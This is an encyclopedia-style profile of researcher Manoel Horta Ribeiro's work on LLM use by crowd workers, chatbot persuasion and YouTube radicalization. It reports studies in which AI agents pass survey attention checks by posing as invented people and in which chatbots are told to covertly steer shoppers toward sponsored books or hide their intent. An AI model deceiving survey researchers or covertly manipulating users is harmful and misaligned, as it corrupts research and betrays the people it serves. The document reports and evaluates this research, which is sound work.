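# Manoel Horta Ribeiro on persuasion by language models, online platforms and content moderation

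## Horta Ribeiro's career and the reliability of online research data

Manoel Horta Ribeiro is a computer scientist at Princeton University who studies how online platforms and AI chatbots change what people believe and do. His field, computational social science, uses large digital records and online experiments to study human behaviour. Among other questions, he has studied whether a chatbot can out-argue a person, whether YouTube's recommendations lead viewers toward extremist channels, and what happens to a community after a platform bans it. Nearly all of his papers have co-authors, and the first author is often a student he advised.

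Horta Ribeiro studied computer science at the Federal University of Minas Gerais (UFMG) in Belo Horizonte, Brazil, where he earned a bachelor's degree in 2017 and a master's in 2019. From 2019 to 2024 he did his doctorate under Robert West at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. During those years he also worked for companies that he studies. He was an intern at Facebook in 2021, a contractor for its parent company Meta until 2022, and both a contractor for Reddit and an intern at Microsoft Research in 2023. He became an assistant professor at Princeton in January 2025 and leads the Humans and Machines Lab there.

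Some of the moderation studies are joint work with the company under study, Meta or Reddit. Only the company can switch a feature on for half of its users, but it also has a stake in how the result looks. Researchers without such a partner struggle to get data. In *Manoel Horta Ribeiro, expert in social computing, joins the faculty* (2025), Schwarz quotes Horta Ribeiro as saying that platforms have no census bureau "that will hand you the data", so he often scrapes it or looks for another way to get it.

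*Media Bias Monitor* and *On Microtargeting Socially Divisive Ads* (2018), a study of Russia-linked Facebook ads, cover related subjects, but their first author is a different researcher, Filipe N. Ribeiro.

### What each kind of study can prove

Horta Ribeiro's research draws on five kinds of evidence. Platform records are the posts, comments and views that a site stores or displays. They can establish what a very large number of people did, but seldom why. An audit tests an algorithm from outside by feeding it inputs and recording its outputs. An audit of a recommender system, the algorithm that chooses which videos or posts to suggest, can prove what the system offers but not what real users would click. A simulation, in which artificial users move through a model of a platform, can prove at most that certain assumptions are enough to produce a certain pattern.

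The other two kinds test for cause and effect. A natural experiment treats an outside event, such as a ban, as if it were an experiment. It can show that the event caused a change if nothing else relevant happened at the same time. A randomized trial avoids this problem by assigning people to conditions by chance. If the groups later differ by more than luck would explain, the condition caused the difference. The trial shows this only for the people who took part and the setting they were in.

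Many researchers recruit trial participants online through marketplaces such as Prolific or, until recently, Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), where crowd workers do small paid tasks. Horta Ribeiro's trial of GPT-4 as a debating opponent used Prolific. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, crowd workers can paste a task into a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that writes and converses, and submit the output. A researcher who does not notice then collects data about a model instead of a person.

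### Crowd workers who use language models

In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (June 2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West tried to find out how often this happens. The title plays on "artificial artificial intelligence", an old nickname for MTurk that referred to humans doing work that looked automated. The team reused a task from a 2019 study of Horta Ribeiro's, in which workers had condensed the abstracts of medical papers. Those earlier summaries predated ChatGPT by years, so the team knew people had written them. The new workers earned a dollar for condensing one of 16 abstracts to about 100 words. Forty-four workers submitted 48 summaries, and 46 remained after the team removed duplicates.

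In a test, the commercial detector GPTZero identified only six of ten summaries that the team had generated with ChatGPT, so they trained a detector for this one task. They used the 16 abstracts and 128 of the 2019 summaries as examples of human writing, and 320 ChatGPT summaries as examples of machine writing. The detector was right 99% of the time on texts held back from training, and 97% of the time when the abstract was also held back.

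The detector flagged 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) when the cut-off was a 50% probability of machine authorship, and 15 (33%) when the cut-off was 98%. The paper's headline estimate that 33–46% of the summaries involved an LLM therefore reflects the choice of cut-off, not a margin of error. The 95% confidence intervals around the two figures together span 20% to 61%.

The team also checked the detector's results against logs of typing and pasting from the task page, which the detector had not used. Workers had pasted something into 41 of the 46 summaries. The detector classified the other five, which were typed from start to finish, as human-written. Pasting alone is weak evidence of LLM use, because many workers copied sentences from the abstract, so the team also measured how much of each pasted summary matched the abstract. The detector had flagged ten of the 13 summaries with an overlap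 below 10%. This text came from somewhere other than the abstract, most likely an LLM. However, five typed summaries are too few to test well for false positives. The team had also picked a task that is tedious for people and easy for an LLM, so the result does not carry over to multiple-choice surveys.

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, went on to a larger sample on Prolific, with co-authors from Prolific and Microsoft. In early July 2023, 168 workers did the same task with no instructions about AI, and three ways of counting put LLM use between 33% and 35%. Three weeks later came a randomized trial with 720 workers. Some read no request about AI. Others read an indirect one, which asked for the best "human generated" answers in the worker's own words, or a direct one, which told them not to use ChatGPT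 or similar tools and warned of monitoring. The page design varied too: an ordinary page, a page that showed the abstract as an image, or a page that disabled copying and pasting. Crossing the two gave nine groups, with these estimates of LLM use:

| | Ordinary page | Abstract as image | No copy-paste |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
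| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request combined with either hurdle cut LLM use by a little over 40%, but nothing tested brought it close to zero. The polite, indirect request had no detectable effect across the whole trial (a drop of two points, p = 0.38).

Asking workers afterwards whether they used an LLM is a poor substitute for detection. The team identified 31 workers by two crude but reliable signs of LLM use. They either finished faster than anyone could read and type, or pasted text with the trailing blank lines that ChatGPT's web page adds. Only 11 of them admitted it, although the questionnaire promised that they would not be penalised for doing so. Blocking paste prevents workers from pasting LLM output, but it also removes the second sign.

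Summaries that the detector classified as LLM-written kept 40.1% of the abstract's key terms, against 31.2% for those classified as human, so by this measure they were better. They were also much more alike from one worker to the next (45.6% against 27.1% on a score of shared wording), which is a problem for research on how people differ. Among the summaries classified as human, the direct request lowered the retention of key terms by 6.2% (p = 0.009). Veselovsky and colleagues read this as a loss of quality among people told to work unaided. Some of the drop may be an artefact. LLM summaries that the detector misses raise the average of the group classified as human, so a request that removes a few of them will lower that average even if nobody writes any worse.

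### Having the model write the data

Instead of hiring workers who use ChatGPT, researchers could generate data with it themselves. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Faithful Synthetic Data with Large Language Models*, tested a version of this on sarcasm, which is so rare in online text that collecting examples by hand is slow. They had ChatGPT write sarcastic and non-sarcastic posts, trained a small classifier on them, and tested it on real tweets that people had labelled. With a simple prompt, ChatGPT covered only a few topics and produced shallow sarcasm, with sentences that opened with "Oh" or "Wow".

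The team tried three remedies. Grounding puts a real tweet into the prompt and asks for similar ones, or for a rewrite. A taxonomy-based prompt has the model first list ways a text can be sarcastic, such as irony or understatement, and then write a text using one of them. In filtering, a second classifier learns to tell real posts from synthetic ones, and the researchers discard the generated posts it identifies as synthetic.

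The measure was macro-F1, which averages a classifier's performance over the two classes, so a classifier that ignores the rarer class scores poorly. Calling every tweet non-sarcastic scores 0.43. Training on posts from the simple prompt gave 0.48, and grounding gave 0.55, the best of the synthetic sets. Adding a taxonomy to grounding lowered the score to 0.51, and adding a filter lowered it to 0.26. According to the paper's abstract, all three strategies improved performance, but the results contradict this for filtering, which scored lower than calling every tweet non-sarcastic.

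A detector mistook 20% of the taxonomy posts for real ones, compared with 13–15% of the grounded posts, but training on the grounded posts produced a better classifier. Training on real tweets gave a score of 0.60, and asking ChatGPT to label the test tweets directly came within 0.01 of that. Synthetic data therefore made it possible to train a small, cheap classifier, with some loss of accuracy. These results cover one task and the ChatGPT of spring 2023, and the three remedies could well rank differently with the far stronger models of 2026.

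Some peer reviewers, like some crowd workers, use language models to write. In *The AI Review Lottery*, Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) estimated that reviewers used AI to help write at least 15.8% of the 28,028 peer reviews at the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. Among papers with borderline scores, those with an AI-assisted review were 4.9 percentage points more likely to be accepted than closely matched papers without one. This comparison is weaker evidence that AI assistance affected acceptance than a randomized experiment would be.

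### Software that takes the whole survey

The workers in 2023 pasted text by hand, but by 2025 software could do the entire job. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent on OpenAI's o4-mini model. The agent reads each survey page, answers in keeping with an invented age, income and education, remembers its earlier answers, and types with plausible mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, the trick questions that researchers use to weed out careless participants and simple bots. This showed that such an agent is possible, but Westwood wrote that there was no precise measure of how many are in use.

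Two co-authors of the 2023 prevention study disagreed with Westwood. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish a person who gets help from an LLM, an agent that completes a survey after a human gives it the link, and an agent that maintains an account on a survey platform for months without being detected. They argue that Westwood demonstrated only the second and that the third is much harder. *PNAS*, which had published Westwood's article, rejected the letter. One of the letter's authors works for Prolific, and another used to advise the company.

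A study that Prolific paid for has the same conflict of interest. Retraction Watch reported in *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* that Prolific's detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies, but around 16% of 400 from MTurk. Westwood objected that outsiders cannot check the tool.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues published better evidence in October 2026, in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person, to several AI agents, and to participants from seven online platforms. The in-person group makes the study valuable because it shows which tests ordinary people fail. They kept five tests. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five, as did every commercial agent that ran on simple instructions. The failure rate was 6.0% on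 Prolific, which was statistically indistinguishable from the in-person rate, and 41.0% on MTurk. An agent whose designer knew the tests in advance passed every time, but it cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid a dollar.

The MTurk figure may not be a count of AI agents, since people who look up or paste answers can also fail the tests. Andrew Gordon, who led the Prolific-funded study, told Retraction Watch that the answers flagged on MTurk were too poor to come from a modern chatbot and looked like those of old-fashioned scripted bots. Whatever their source, the flagged responses distorted results. When Zhang and colleagues asked how ethical it is to use AI to fill in surveys, the average rating was 2.33 on MTurk and 0.86 in person, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after they dropped the flagged responses. Random assignment can keep a trial's comparison fair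 by spreading agents evenly across conditions, but the measured effect still combines the treatment's effect on people with its effect on software.

MTurk no longer poses the problem, because Amazon closed it permanently on September 30, 2026. The 2023 studies measured real people getting AI help with their answers, which is harder to track, and Zhang and colleagues concede that their tests may miss it. In a 2024 survey that Westwood cites, 34.3% of a Prolific sample said they had used AI on open-ended questions. If they were as reluctant to admit it as people were in 2023, the true share was higher. In *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) recorded 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot study copying or pasting. Many of the answers read like a chatbot's, but the team did not establish how many a chatbot had written.

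## Experiments on persuasion by chatbots

Horta Ribeiro's experiments on persuasion bear on whether chatbots persuade people better than humans do, whether personal data makes chatbots more persuasive, and whether they influence people outside experiments. Other teams have since shown that AI can out-persuade even expert humans, but Horta Ribeiro and his co-authors have had to correct their own result on personal data, and little is known about chatbots' influence in everyday use.

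### The GPT-4 debate trial

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial in which people held short written debates with another person or with GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023. The team recruited 900 US adults on Prolific between December 2023 and April 2024. Participants first gave their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. A web platform then paired each participant with a random opponent, gave the pair one of 30 propositions on American political and social issues, and randomly assigned who would argue each side, regardless of the participants' own views.

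Before learning which side they would argue, participants had a minute to rate their agreement with the proposition from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They then had four minutes to write an opening argument, three to rebut their opponent and three to conclude. Afterwards they rated the proposition again and said whether they thought they had debated a person or an AI.

The opponent was either a human or GPT-4, and either did or did not see the participant's survey answers. The team sorted the topics into three groups by how strongly people felt about them, from the weakest (such as whether to keep the penny) to the strongest (such as whether colleges should consider race in admissions). This 2 × 2 × 3 design has 12 conditions, with 50 debates in each. When GPT-4 received the survey answers, its prompt also included an instruction to "astutely use this information" to make its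 arguments more convincing.

The team reversed the ratings of people who had argued for the proposition (a 2 became a 4), so that a higher number always meant more agreement with the opponent. The main result is an odds ratio for a final rating above a given point on the scale, where the odds are the chance of such a rating divided by the chance of a rating at or below that point. The odds were 81.2% higher for people who debated GPT-4 with access to their data than for people who debated a human without such access (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%). If 30% of the people who debated a human ended up on their opponent's side, about 44% of comparable people who debated GPT-4 with this access would do so.

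The abstract also states that the informed GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time. This is the same result as the odds of 1.812 to 1, expressed as a probability (1.812/2.812). It leaves out the cases in which GPT-4 and the human were equally persuasive, and it is not the share of people who changed their minds. As a probability, the confidence interval runs from 56% to 72%, where 50% would mean no difference.

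Participants who debated a human, or GPT-4 without personal data, tended to shift away from their opponent and toward the side they had just argued for. Only GPT-4 with personal data avoided this. Its advantage over human opponents, 0.36 points on the five-point scale, therefore comes partly from the absence of this shift. On the topics with the strongest opinions, the advantage was no longer significant (64.2% higher odds, interval −14.7% to +216.1%), but the interval is too wide to show whether firm opinions are harder to change.

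About three-quarters of the people who debated GPT-4 recognised it as an AI. People who believed they faced an AI moved further toward their opponent's position, possibly because it is easier to concede to a machine. When the team adjusted for this belief, the informed GPT-4 kept most of its advantage (70.2% higher odds).

### What personal data adds

Without personal data, GPT-4's odds were 21.9% higher than those of human opponents, but the interval ran from −16.2% to +77.3%, so the trial did not establish that it had any advantage. The 2025 article also compared GPT-4 with and without the data directly and reported a significant difference (p = 0.04). That comparison is needed to attribute GPT-4's advantage to the data, because a significant result with the data and a non-significant one without it do not by themselves show that the two differ.

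The figure came from a calculation error. In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reported that the odds were actually 48.7% higher with personal data than without it, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6% (p = 0.07). The trial therefore does not show that personal data helped, although a sizeable benefit remains possible.

The corrected article urges caution about crediting personalization, but it still states that GPT-4 used personal information more effectively than humans did. The results don't support that claim. It requires GPT-4 to have gained more from the data than humans did, and neither effect was distinguishable from zero. Humans who saw their opponent's data did slightly worse than humans who did not (15.7% lower odds, p = 0.38). The team had also found no meaningful difference in writing style between GPT-4 with and without the data, and had guessed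 that GPT-4 raised different issues when it had the data. After the correction, chance could account for some or all of the difference in persuasiveness between the two versions.

*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the debate trial, cited experiments from 2023 with conflicting results on whether tailoring messages to readers makes them more persuasive. Hackenburg and Margetts gave GPT-4 demographic and political data about its readers and found no significant benefit. Matz and colleagues found that messages ChatGPT tailored to a reader's psychological profile were more influential than generic ones.

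A much larger test suggests that personalization plays a small role. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran experiments with nearly 77,000 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its prompt made it up to 27% more persuasive. Personalization had a smaller effect than either. Still, the six survey answers used in the debate trial are a tiny part of what a chatbot can learn from months of conversation. Salvi and colleagues expected richer data, such as personality traits, to have a stronger effect.

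### Comparisons with human persuaders

The human opponents in the debate trial were crowd workers who earned $3.15 for about 16 minutes, had little time to think, and often argued for something they did not believe, so they were not a demanding benchmark. The team checked whether this mismatch in beliefs mattered by keeping only the opponents who agreed with their assigned side. The informed GPT-4 still did better, but so few debates were left that the interval ran from 6.2% to 367.3% higher odds. The team also dropped 20 debates in which a participant seemed to have used an LLM. If it missed any, some of the human opponents' arguments came partly from an LLM.

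Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between LLMs and humans (an average gap of 0.02 standard deviations in the LLMs' favour, p = 0.53). About three-quarters of the variation between the estimates reflected real differences between the studies rather than sampling error, so the average describes few of them well. Seven of the 12 estimates came from single messages rather than conversations, and five came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5.

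When Hölbling and colleagues adjusted for model, format and subject together, the estimated effect was much larger for conversations than for single messages. But the same analysis also ranked the GPT-3 models above GPT-4, and they warn that with so few studies it may be fitting noise. The meta-analysis also can't independently confirm the debate trial's results, because that trial supplied two of its 12 estimates, including the only one with personalization.

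The search for those seven studies ended in May 2025, and the models have changed a great deal since. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This is far stronger evidence than a win over hurried crowd workers, and it shows an effect on what people did, whereas the debate trial collected only ratings.

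### Chatbots that promote products

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) also measured what people did, not just what they said. They recruited 2,012 regular eBook readers on Prolific and asked each to choose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants would receive the book after the study. Some used a search engine, and others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

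Software marked a fifth of the products as sponsored at random. The sponsored books were therefore no better than the others on average, and a person whom the promotion did not affect would pick one about 20% of the time. There were five conditions:

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
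| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search box with a chatbot made no significant difference. Selection of sponsored books rose sharply when the researchers instructed the model to steer people toward them, and the results were similar for all five models. The experiment therefore measures what a company could achieve with such an instruction, not what chatbots do by default. The 22.4% rate under search placement was statistically indistinguishable from chance, so the abstract's description of the effect as nearly triple that of search placement compares a persuasive chatbot with almost no influence.

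Detection accuracy combines whether people noticed any steering with whether they could then name the promoted books. Only 22.3% of people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias. Those who did were right about 80% of the books they named, and multiplying the two percentages gives the 17.9% in the table. The 35.1% in the labelled condition is probably lower than the share of people who saw the labels, because the researchers asked about bias, and a shopper can read "Sponsored" next to a book without concluding that the chatbot's advice is biased.

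The fall from 61.2% to 55.5% with labels was not statistically significant, but labels may still have an effect. The team planned the trial to detect differences of about ten percentage points, and the standard errors are compatible with a true reduction of anything from zero to about 12 points. The team ran the labelled and covert conditions in February 2026, two weeks after the other three, so random assignment does not fully protect comparisons between the two batches.

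The researchers classified the persuasive tactics in the transcripts. Nearly every description of a sponsored book used superlatives or emotional language. The tactics that best predicted a sponsored choice made the other books less attractive, either by attaching caveats to them or by describing them briefly and flatly. Tailoring the pitch to what the shopper had said also predicted a sponsored choice. These are correlations, since the models chose their tactics in response to each conversation. A shopper already leaning toward a sponsored book may have prompted the model to use these tactics more.

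After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take a dollar instead. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, with no significant differences between conditions, although the team had predicted that the chatbots would raise this share. Salvi and colleagues interpret the null result as a sign of "genuine conviction" among the people the chatbot had steered. Another interpretation is that few participants had strong convictions about their choice, since roughly two-thirds in every condition preferred a dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average.

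The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. The share of participants keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the three persuasion conditions, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. It hardly changed in the search condition. The team could not supply the eBooks, so it paid the book's price to each participant who had kept one. Participants did not know this when they chose, but they were not spending their own money.

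### Personalized answers about the 2026 election

Princeton researchers have also examined what a commercial chatbot tells users when nobody has instructed it to persuade them. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an audit of 160 people's own ChatGPT accounts in five states with competitive Senate races, in the last days before the November midterms. A browser extension sent questions about candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and how to vote. It sent each question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory feature, which draws on a user's past conversations, turned on and twice with it off.

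Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated the slant of every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), with the memory setting hidden. ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary, so the researchers compared the gap between answers with and without memory to the gap between two answers under the same setting. Memory widened the gap by 0.12 standard deviations, about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. On average, it moved answers 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's party (p < 0.05).

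This is a small shift. The post illustrates it with a Michigan Democrat whose answer went from 0 to −3 when memory was on, many times the average shift. Only two of 576 answers to questions about how to vote contained outright endorsements, both with memory on. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised.

The audit measured the answers, not their effect on readers, so it cannot show that anyone's opinion changed. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes its analysis as preliminary and warns that the numbers may change. Horta Ribeiro's involvement, if any, is unconfirmed. The repost by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy lists only the center in its byline. The Humans and Machines Lab is affiliated with the center, but that does not establish that he was an author.

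*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) provides the nearest evidence on whether such slant matters. In an experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. If deliberate covert argument does so little, a slight, unplanned slant toward views that users already hold probably changes few votes.

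The covert chatbot in the book experiment had a much larger effect. With it, 40.7% of people chose a sponsored book, compared with 26.8% when the chatbot only listed those books first. This may be because people choosing among unfamiliar books have little information besides the chatbot's descriptions, and the researchers had asked participants not to look the books up elsewhere. People usually already have opinions about economic policy and other sources of information on it. This explanation is plausible, but neither experiment tested it.

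### Policy recommendations and views on AI risk

In the 2025 debate paper, Salvi and colleagues urged online platforms to do more to counter AI-driven persuasion. They suggested that LLMs could help by writing personalized replies to disinformation. They presented microtargeting, the tailoring of messages to individuals, as the main danger, but the correction has weakened that part of the argument. The case for concern about persuasive chatbots in general has grown stronger since 2025, mostly because of other teams' results.

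Salvi and colleagues drew more specific advice from the book experiment. They consider "Sponsored" labels and warnings necessary but far from sufficient when the promotion is part of the conversation. They suggest that regulators may have to require companies to keep recommendations separate from commercial objectives, have independent auditors inspect a chatbot's instructions and behaviour, or restrict the persuasive techniques that shopping chatbots may use. The experiment did not test any of these remedies. They also warn that covert steering could in principle be used for political microtargeting, health misinformation or financial manipulation. The result of Velez and colleagues gives reason to doubt that it would work as well in politics as it did with books.

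The persuasion papers take no position on whether AI could cause a catastrophe or escape human control, and Horta Ribeiro has made no known public statement about it.

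## Online radicalization and YouTube's recommendations

Before his experiments with chatbots, Horta Ribeiro studied hateful and extremist communities online. Researchers cannot randomly assign people to join such communities, so this work relies on platform records, audits and simulations. Much of it concerns a dispute over whether YouTube's recommender system leads people to extremist videos or whether viewers were already looking for them.

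### Hateful users and the manosphere

Most early software for detecting hate speech judged one post at a time. Horta Ribeiro, Calais and colleagues (2018) judged whole accounts in *Characterizing and Detecting Hateful Users on Twitter*, because the meaning of a post often depends on who wrote it and what it replies to. They collected data on 100,386 Twitter users, including the retweets that linked them and up to 200 tweets from each. They flagged users who had used any of 23 terms typical of hate groups, such as "racial treason", and calculated how close everyone else was to them in the retweet network. Crowd workers then read the profiles of 4,972 users at varying distances from those flagged and labelled 544 as hateful.

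The team trained a model that classifies users by their own words and activity and those of the users they are connected to. Given one random hateful user and one random ordinary user, the model scored the hateful one higher 95% of the time, compared with 88% for the best model that ignored the network. Its accuracy was 90.9%, compared with 84.6%, but accuracy is a poor measure here because a model that labeled every user ordinary would be right 89% of the time.

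The network helps because hateful users retweet each other, with 41% of their retweets going to other users labelled hateful. Some of this clustering may come from the sampling, since the team chose whom to label partly by their position in the same network. But the model also did better at identifying accounts that Twitter suspended after the data collection (93% against 89%), and that test did not use the labels. Word lists alone would have missed many of these people, because users labelled hateful used fewer words about hate, anger and violence than ordinary users.

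In *The Evolution of the Manosphere Across the Web* (2020), Horta Ribeiro, Blackburn and colleagues followed whole communities over time. The manosphere is a loose set of online men's movements, many of them hostile to feminism and women. Men's rights activists hold that institutions discriminate against men. Pick-up artists trade techniques for seducing women, some of which amount to harassment. Men Going Their Own Way (MGTOW) think society is irreparably rigged against men and advocate cutting ties with women. Incels, or "involuntary celibates", are mostly young men who share a sense of rejection and a rage toward women.

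The team analysed 28.8 million posts from six standalone forums and 51 subreddits, the topic forums that make up Reddit. Pick-up artists and men's rights activists dominated until about 2011. MGTOW then grew, as did a group of subreddits around r/TheRedPill that mixed ideas from several of the movements. Incels became prominent from 2016.

Some members of the newer groups came from the older ones. More than 30% of the people who commented in MGTOW subreddits in 2012 had commented in men's rights subreddits the year before. That was a couple of dozen people at most, because Mamié, Horta Ribeiro and West (2021) counted only 72 active MGTOW users on Reddit in 2012 in *Are Anti-Feminist Communities Gateways to the Far Right?* The share was still above 20% in 2013. Many people stayed active in both groups, so "migration" partly means joining a second community without leaving the first.

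Incels and MGTOW were also the most hostile, scoring highest on both Perspective, Google's software for rating how toxic a text is, and a count of misogynist terms. Perspective rated most of the standalone forums, including the one incels set up after Reddit banned r/Incels, as more toxic than the matching subreddits, but the count of misogynist terms showed no such difference.

Mamié and colleagues studied whether people moved from the manosphere to the Alt-right, a loose white supremacist movement. They counted how many people who had commented in manosphere communities, but not in Alt-right ones, commented in Alt-right communities in later years. Of those who commented in men's rights subreddits in 2017 and were still active in 2018, about 24% went on to Alt-right subreddits, compared with 5% of people from gaming subreddits. The gap was much smaller on YouTube. In the earliest group,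 from 2006–2012, 15.7% of manosphere commenters went on to Alt-right channels, compared with 13.4% of people who had commented on ordinary media channels.

Reddit ranks posts largely by users' votes, so people evidently move toward the far right without a recommender like YouTube's. YouTube's recommender could still contribute to this shift on YouTube.

### Following commenters on YouTube

The YouTube data came partly from an earlier study, *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* by Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019). Journalists and researchers had described a "pipeline" on the site, in which viewers of provocative but fairly moderate channels gradually move to extremist ones. The audit tested this with three groups of channels:

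| Group | Channels | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual Dark Web (I.D.W.) | 85 | Academics and podcast hosts on controversial subjects such as race and IQ, often without endorsing extreme views |
| Alt-lite | 112 | Activists who reject white supremacy but flirt with related ideas, such as the "Great Replacement" conspiracy theory |
| Alt-right | 84 | Advocates of extreme ideas such as a white ethnostate |

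The dataset included 68 media channels for comparison and covered 349 channels, 330,925 videos and 72 million comments in total. The boundaries between categories are unclear, and the two people who labelled the channels initially agreed on about 76% of them.

YouTube does not publish who watches what, so the team used comments as a stand-in for viewing. They took people who had commented only on I.D.W. or Alt-lite videos in a given period and checked whether they later commented on Alt-right videos. Of those from 2017 whom the team could still follow in 2018, about 12% had commented on Alt-right videos, most of them on only one or two. Among people who had commented only on media channels, around 5% had. The 12% amounts to more than 60,000 people from a starting group of 1.25 million, many of whom left no later comments to follow.

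The team also traced the earlier comments of people who commented on Alt-right videos in 2018. About 40% of them had previously commented only on I.D.W. or Alt-lite videos. The Alt-lite was the more common starting point. Among people with one or two Alt-right comments, 23.3% had started out commenting only on Alt-lite channels and 7.6% only on I.D.W. channels.

Between May and July 2019, the team also recorded which channels and videos YouTube recommended to a visitor who was not logged in. It then simulated viewers who clicked on five recommendations in a row at random. Those who started at an Alt-lite channel and followed channel recommendations came across an Alt-right channel about 4% of the time. With video recommendations, the figure was about 0.05%. This overestimates the real rate, because the simulation excluded recommendations to channels outside the study, which made up more than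 three-quarters of the real video recommendations.

The comments and the crawl are not enough to show that YouTube's algorithm led users to Alt-right videos. A comment shows that someone reached an Alt-right video, but not how. The person may have followed a link from another website, searched for the video, or heard of its maker through a guest appearance on a milder channel. Some people may have held far-right views, or watched far-right videos, long before they first commented on one. The Alt-right also published far more from 2016 on, so active commenters had more chances to come across its videos. The comparison with media channels only partly corrects for this, because people who comment on I.D.W. and Alt-lite videos have different interests from media channel commenters to begin with.

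Recommendations crawled in 2019 cannot explain why commenters began migrating to more extreme channels years earlier. "Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube" acknowledges that it cannot support bold claims about the algorithm. It also claims strong evidence of radicalization, but comments alone cannot prove that, even though only five of 900 randomly chosen comments criticised the video they appeared under.

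### Critics and browsing records

Mark Ledwich and Anna Zaitsev also challenged the idea of algorithmic radicalization in 2019. They found that YouTube's algorithm tended to favour mainstream media over fringe channels, according to *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026). But their study, like the audit's crawl, simulated visitors who were not logged in, so neither captured how YouTube personalizes recommendations based on what a person has watched.

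Kevin Munger and Joseph Phillips objected more broadly that extreme videos thrive because an audience wants them, and YouTube makes it easy and profitable to supply that audience. Mamié and colleagues count the stronger migration on Reddit as evidence for this view.

Records of what people watched provided better evidence. *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) used the desktop browsing histories of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019. Far-right videos did not become more common late in long viewing sessions. They should have if recommendations pulled people toward the far right, because by then the algorithm has had many chances to suggest such videos. Regular viewers of far-right videos were also about three times as likely as the average YouTube user to visit far-right websites, which suggests that their interest came from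 outside YouTube.

People reached 41% of far-right videos from an outside website, 36% from another YouTube video and 8% from YouTube's homepage. Hosseinmardi and colleagues count only the 36% as possible recommendations, but the homepage is also mostly recommendations. Including it raises the share to 44%, still less than the 51% for left-leaning videos.

The team also found no clear sign that "anti-woke" channels, a category made up largely of I.D.W. and similar channels, were a gateway to the far right. In an average month, 2% of their regular viewers moved to the far-right group, compared with 4% from conventional right-wing channels and 1% from centrist ones. This fits the audit's finding that relatively few Alt-right commenters came from the I.D.W. alone. It is a weaker test of the Alt-lite, where the audit had found more movement.

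The browsing histories showed what people watched but not what YouTube recommended to them. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, recorded both. In the second half of 2020, 1,181 Americans used a browser extension that saved the recommendations on their screens. Only 6% watched anything from an extremist channel, and 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on such channels. About 85% of the views of these channels came from people who already subscribed to at least one. People who had expressed more hostility toward women in a 2018 survey tended to watch these channels more.

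Chen and colleagues also counted "rabbit holes", which they defined as cases where a person followed a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel without subscribing to any channel of that type. This happened to 3% of participants and made up 0.01% of all video visits. Under this strict definition, someone who had subscribed to an extremist channel in 2018 because YouTube recommended it would count in 2020 as having sought it out. The result therefore describes YouTube after it changed its algorithm in 2019 to recommend less "borderline" content, and cannot rule out that the earlier algorithm led people to extremist channels.

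### The amplification paradox

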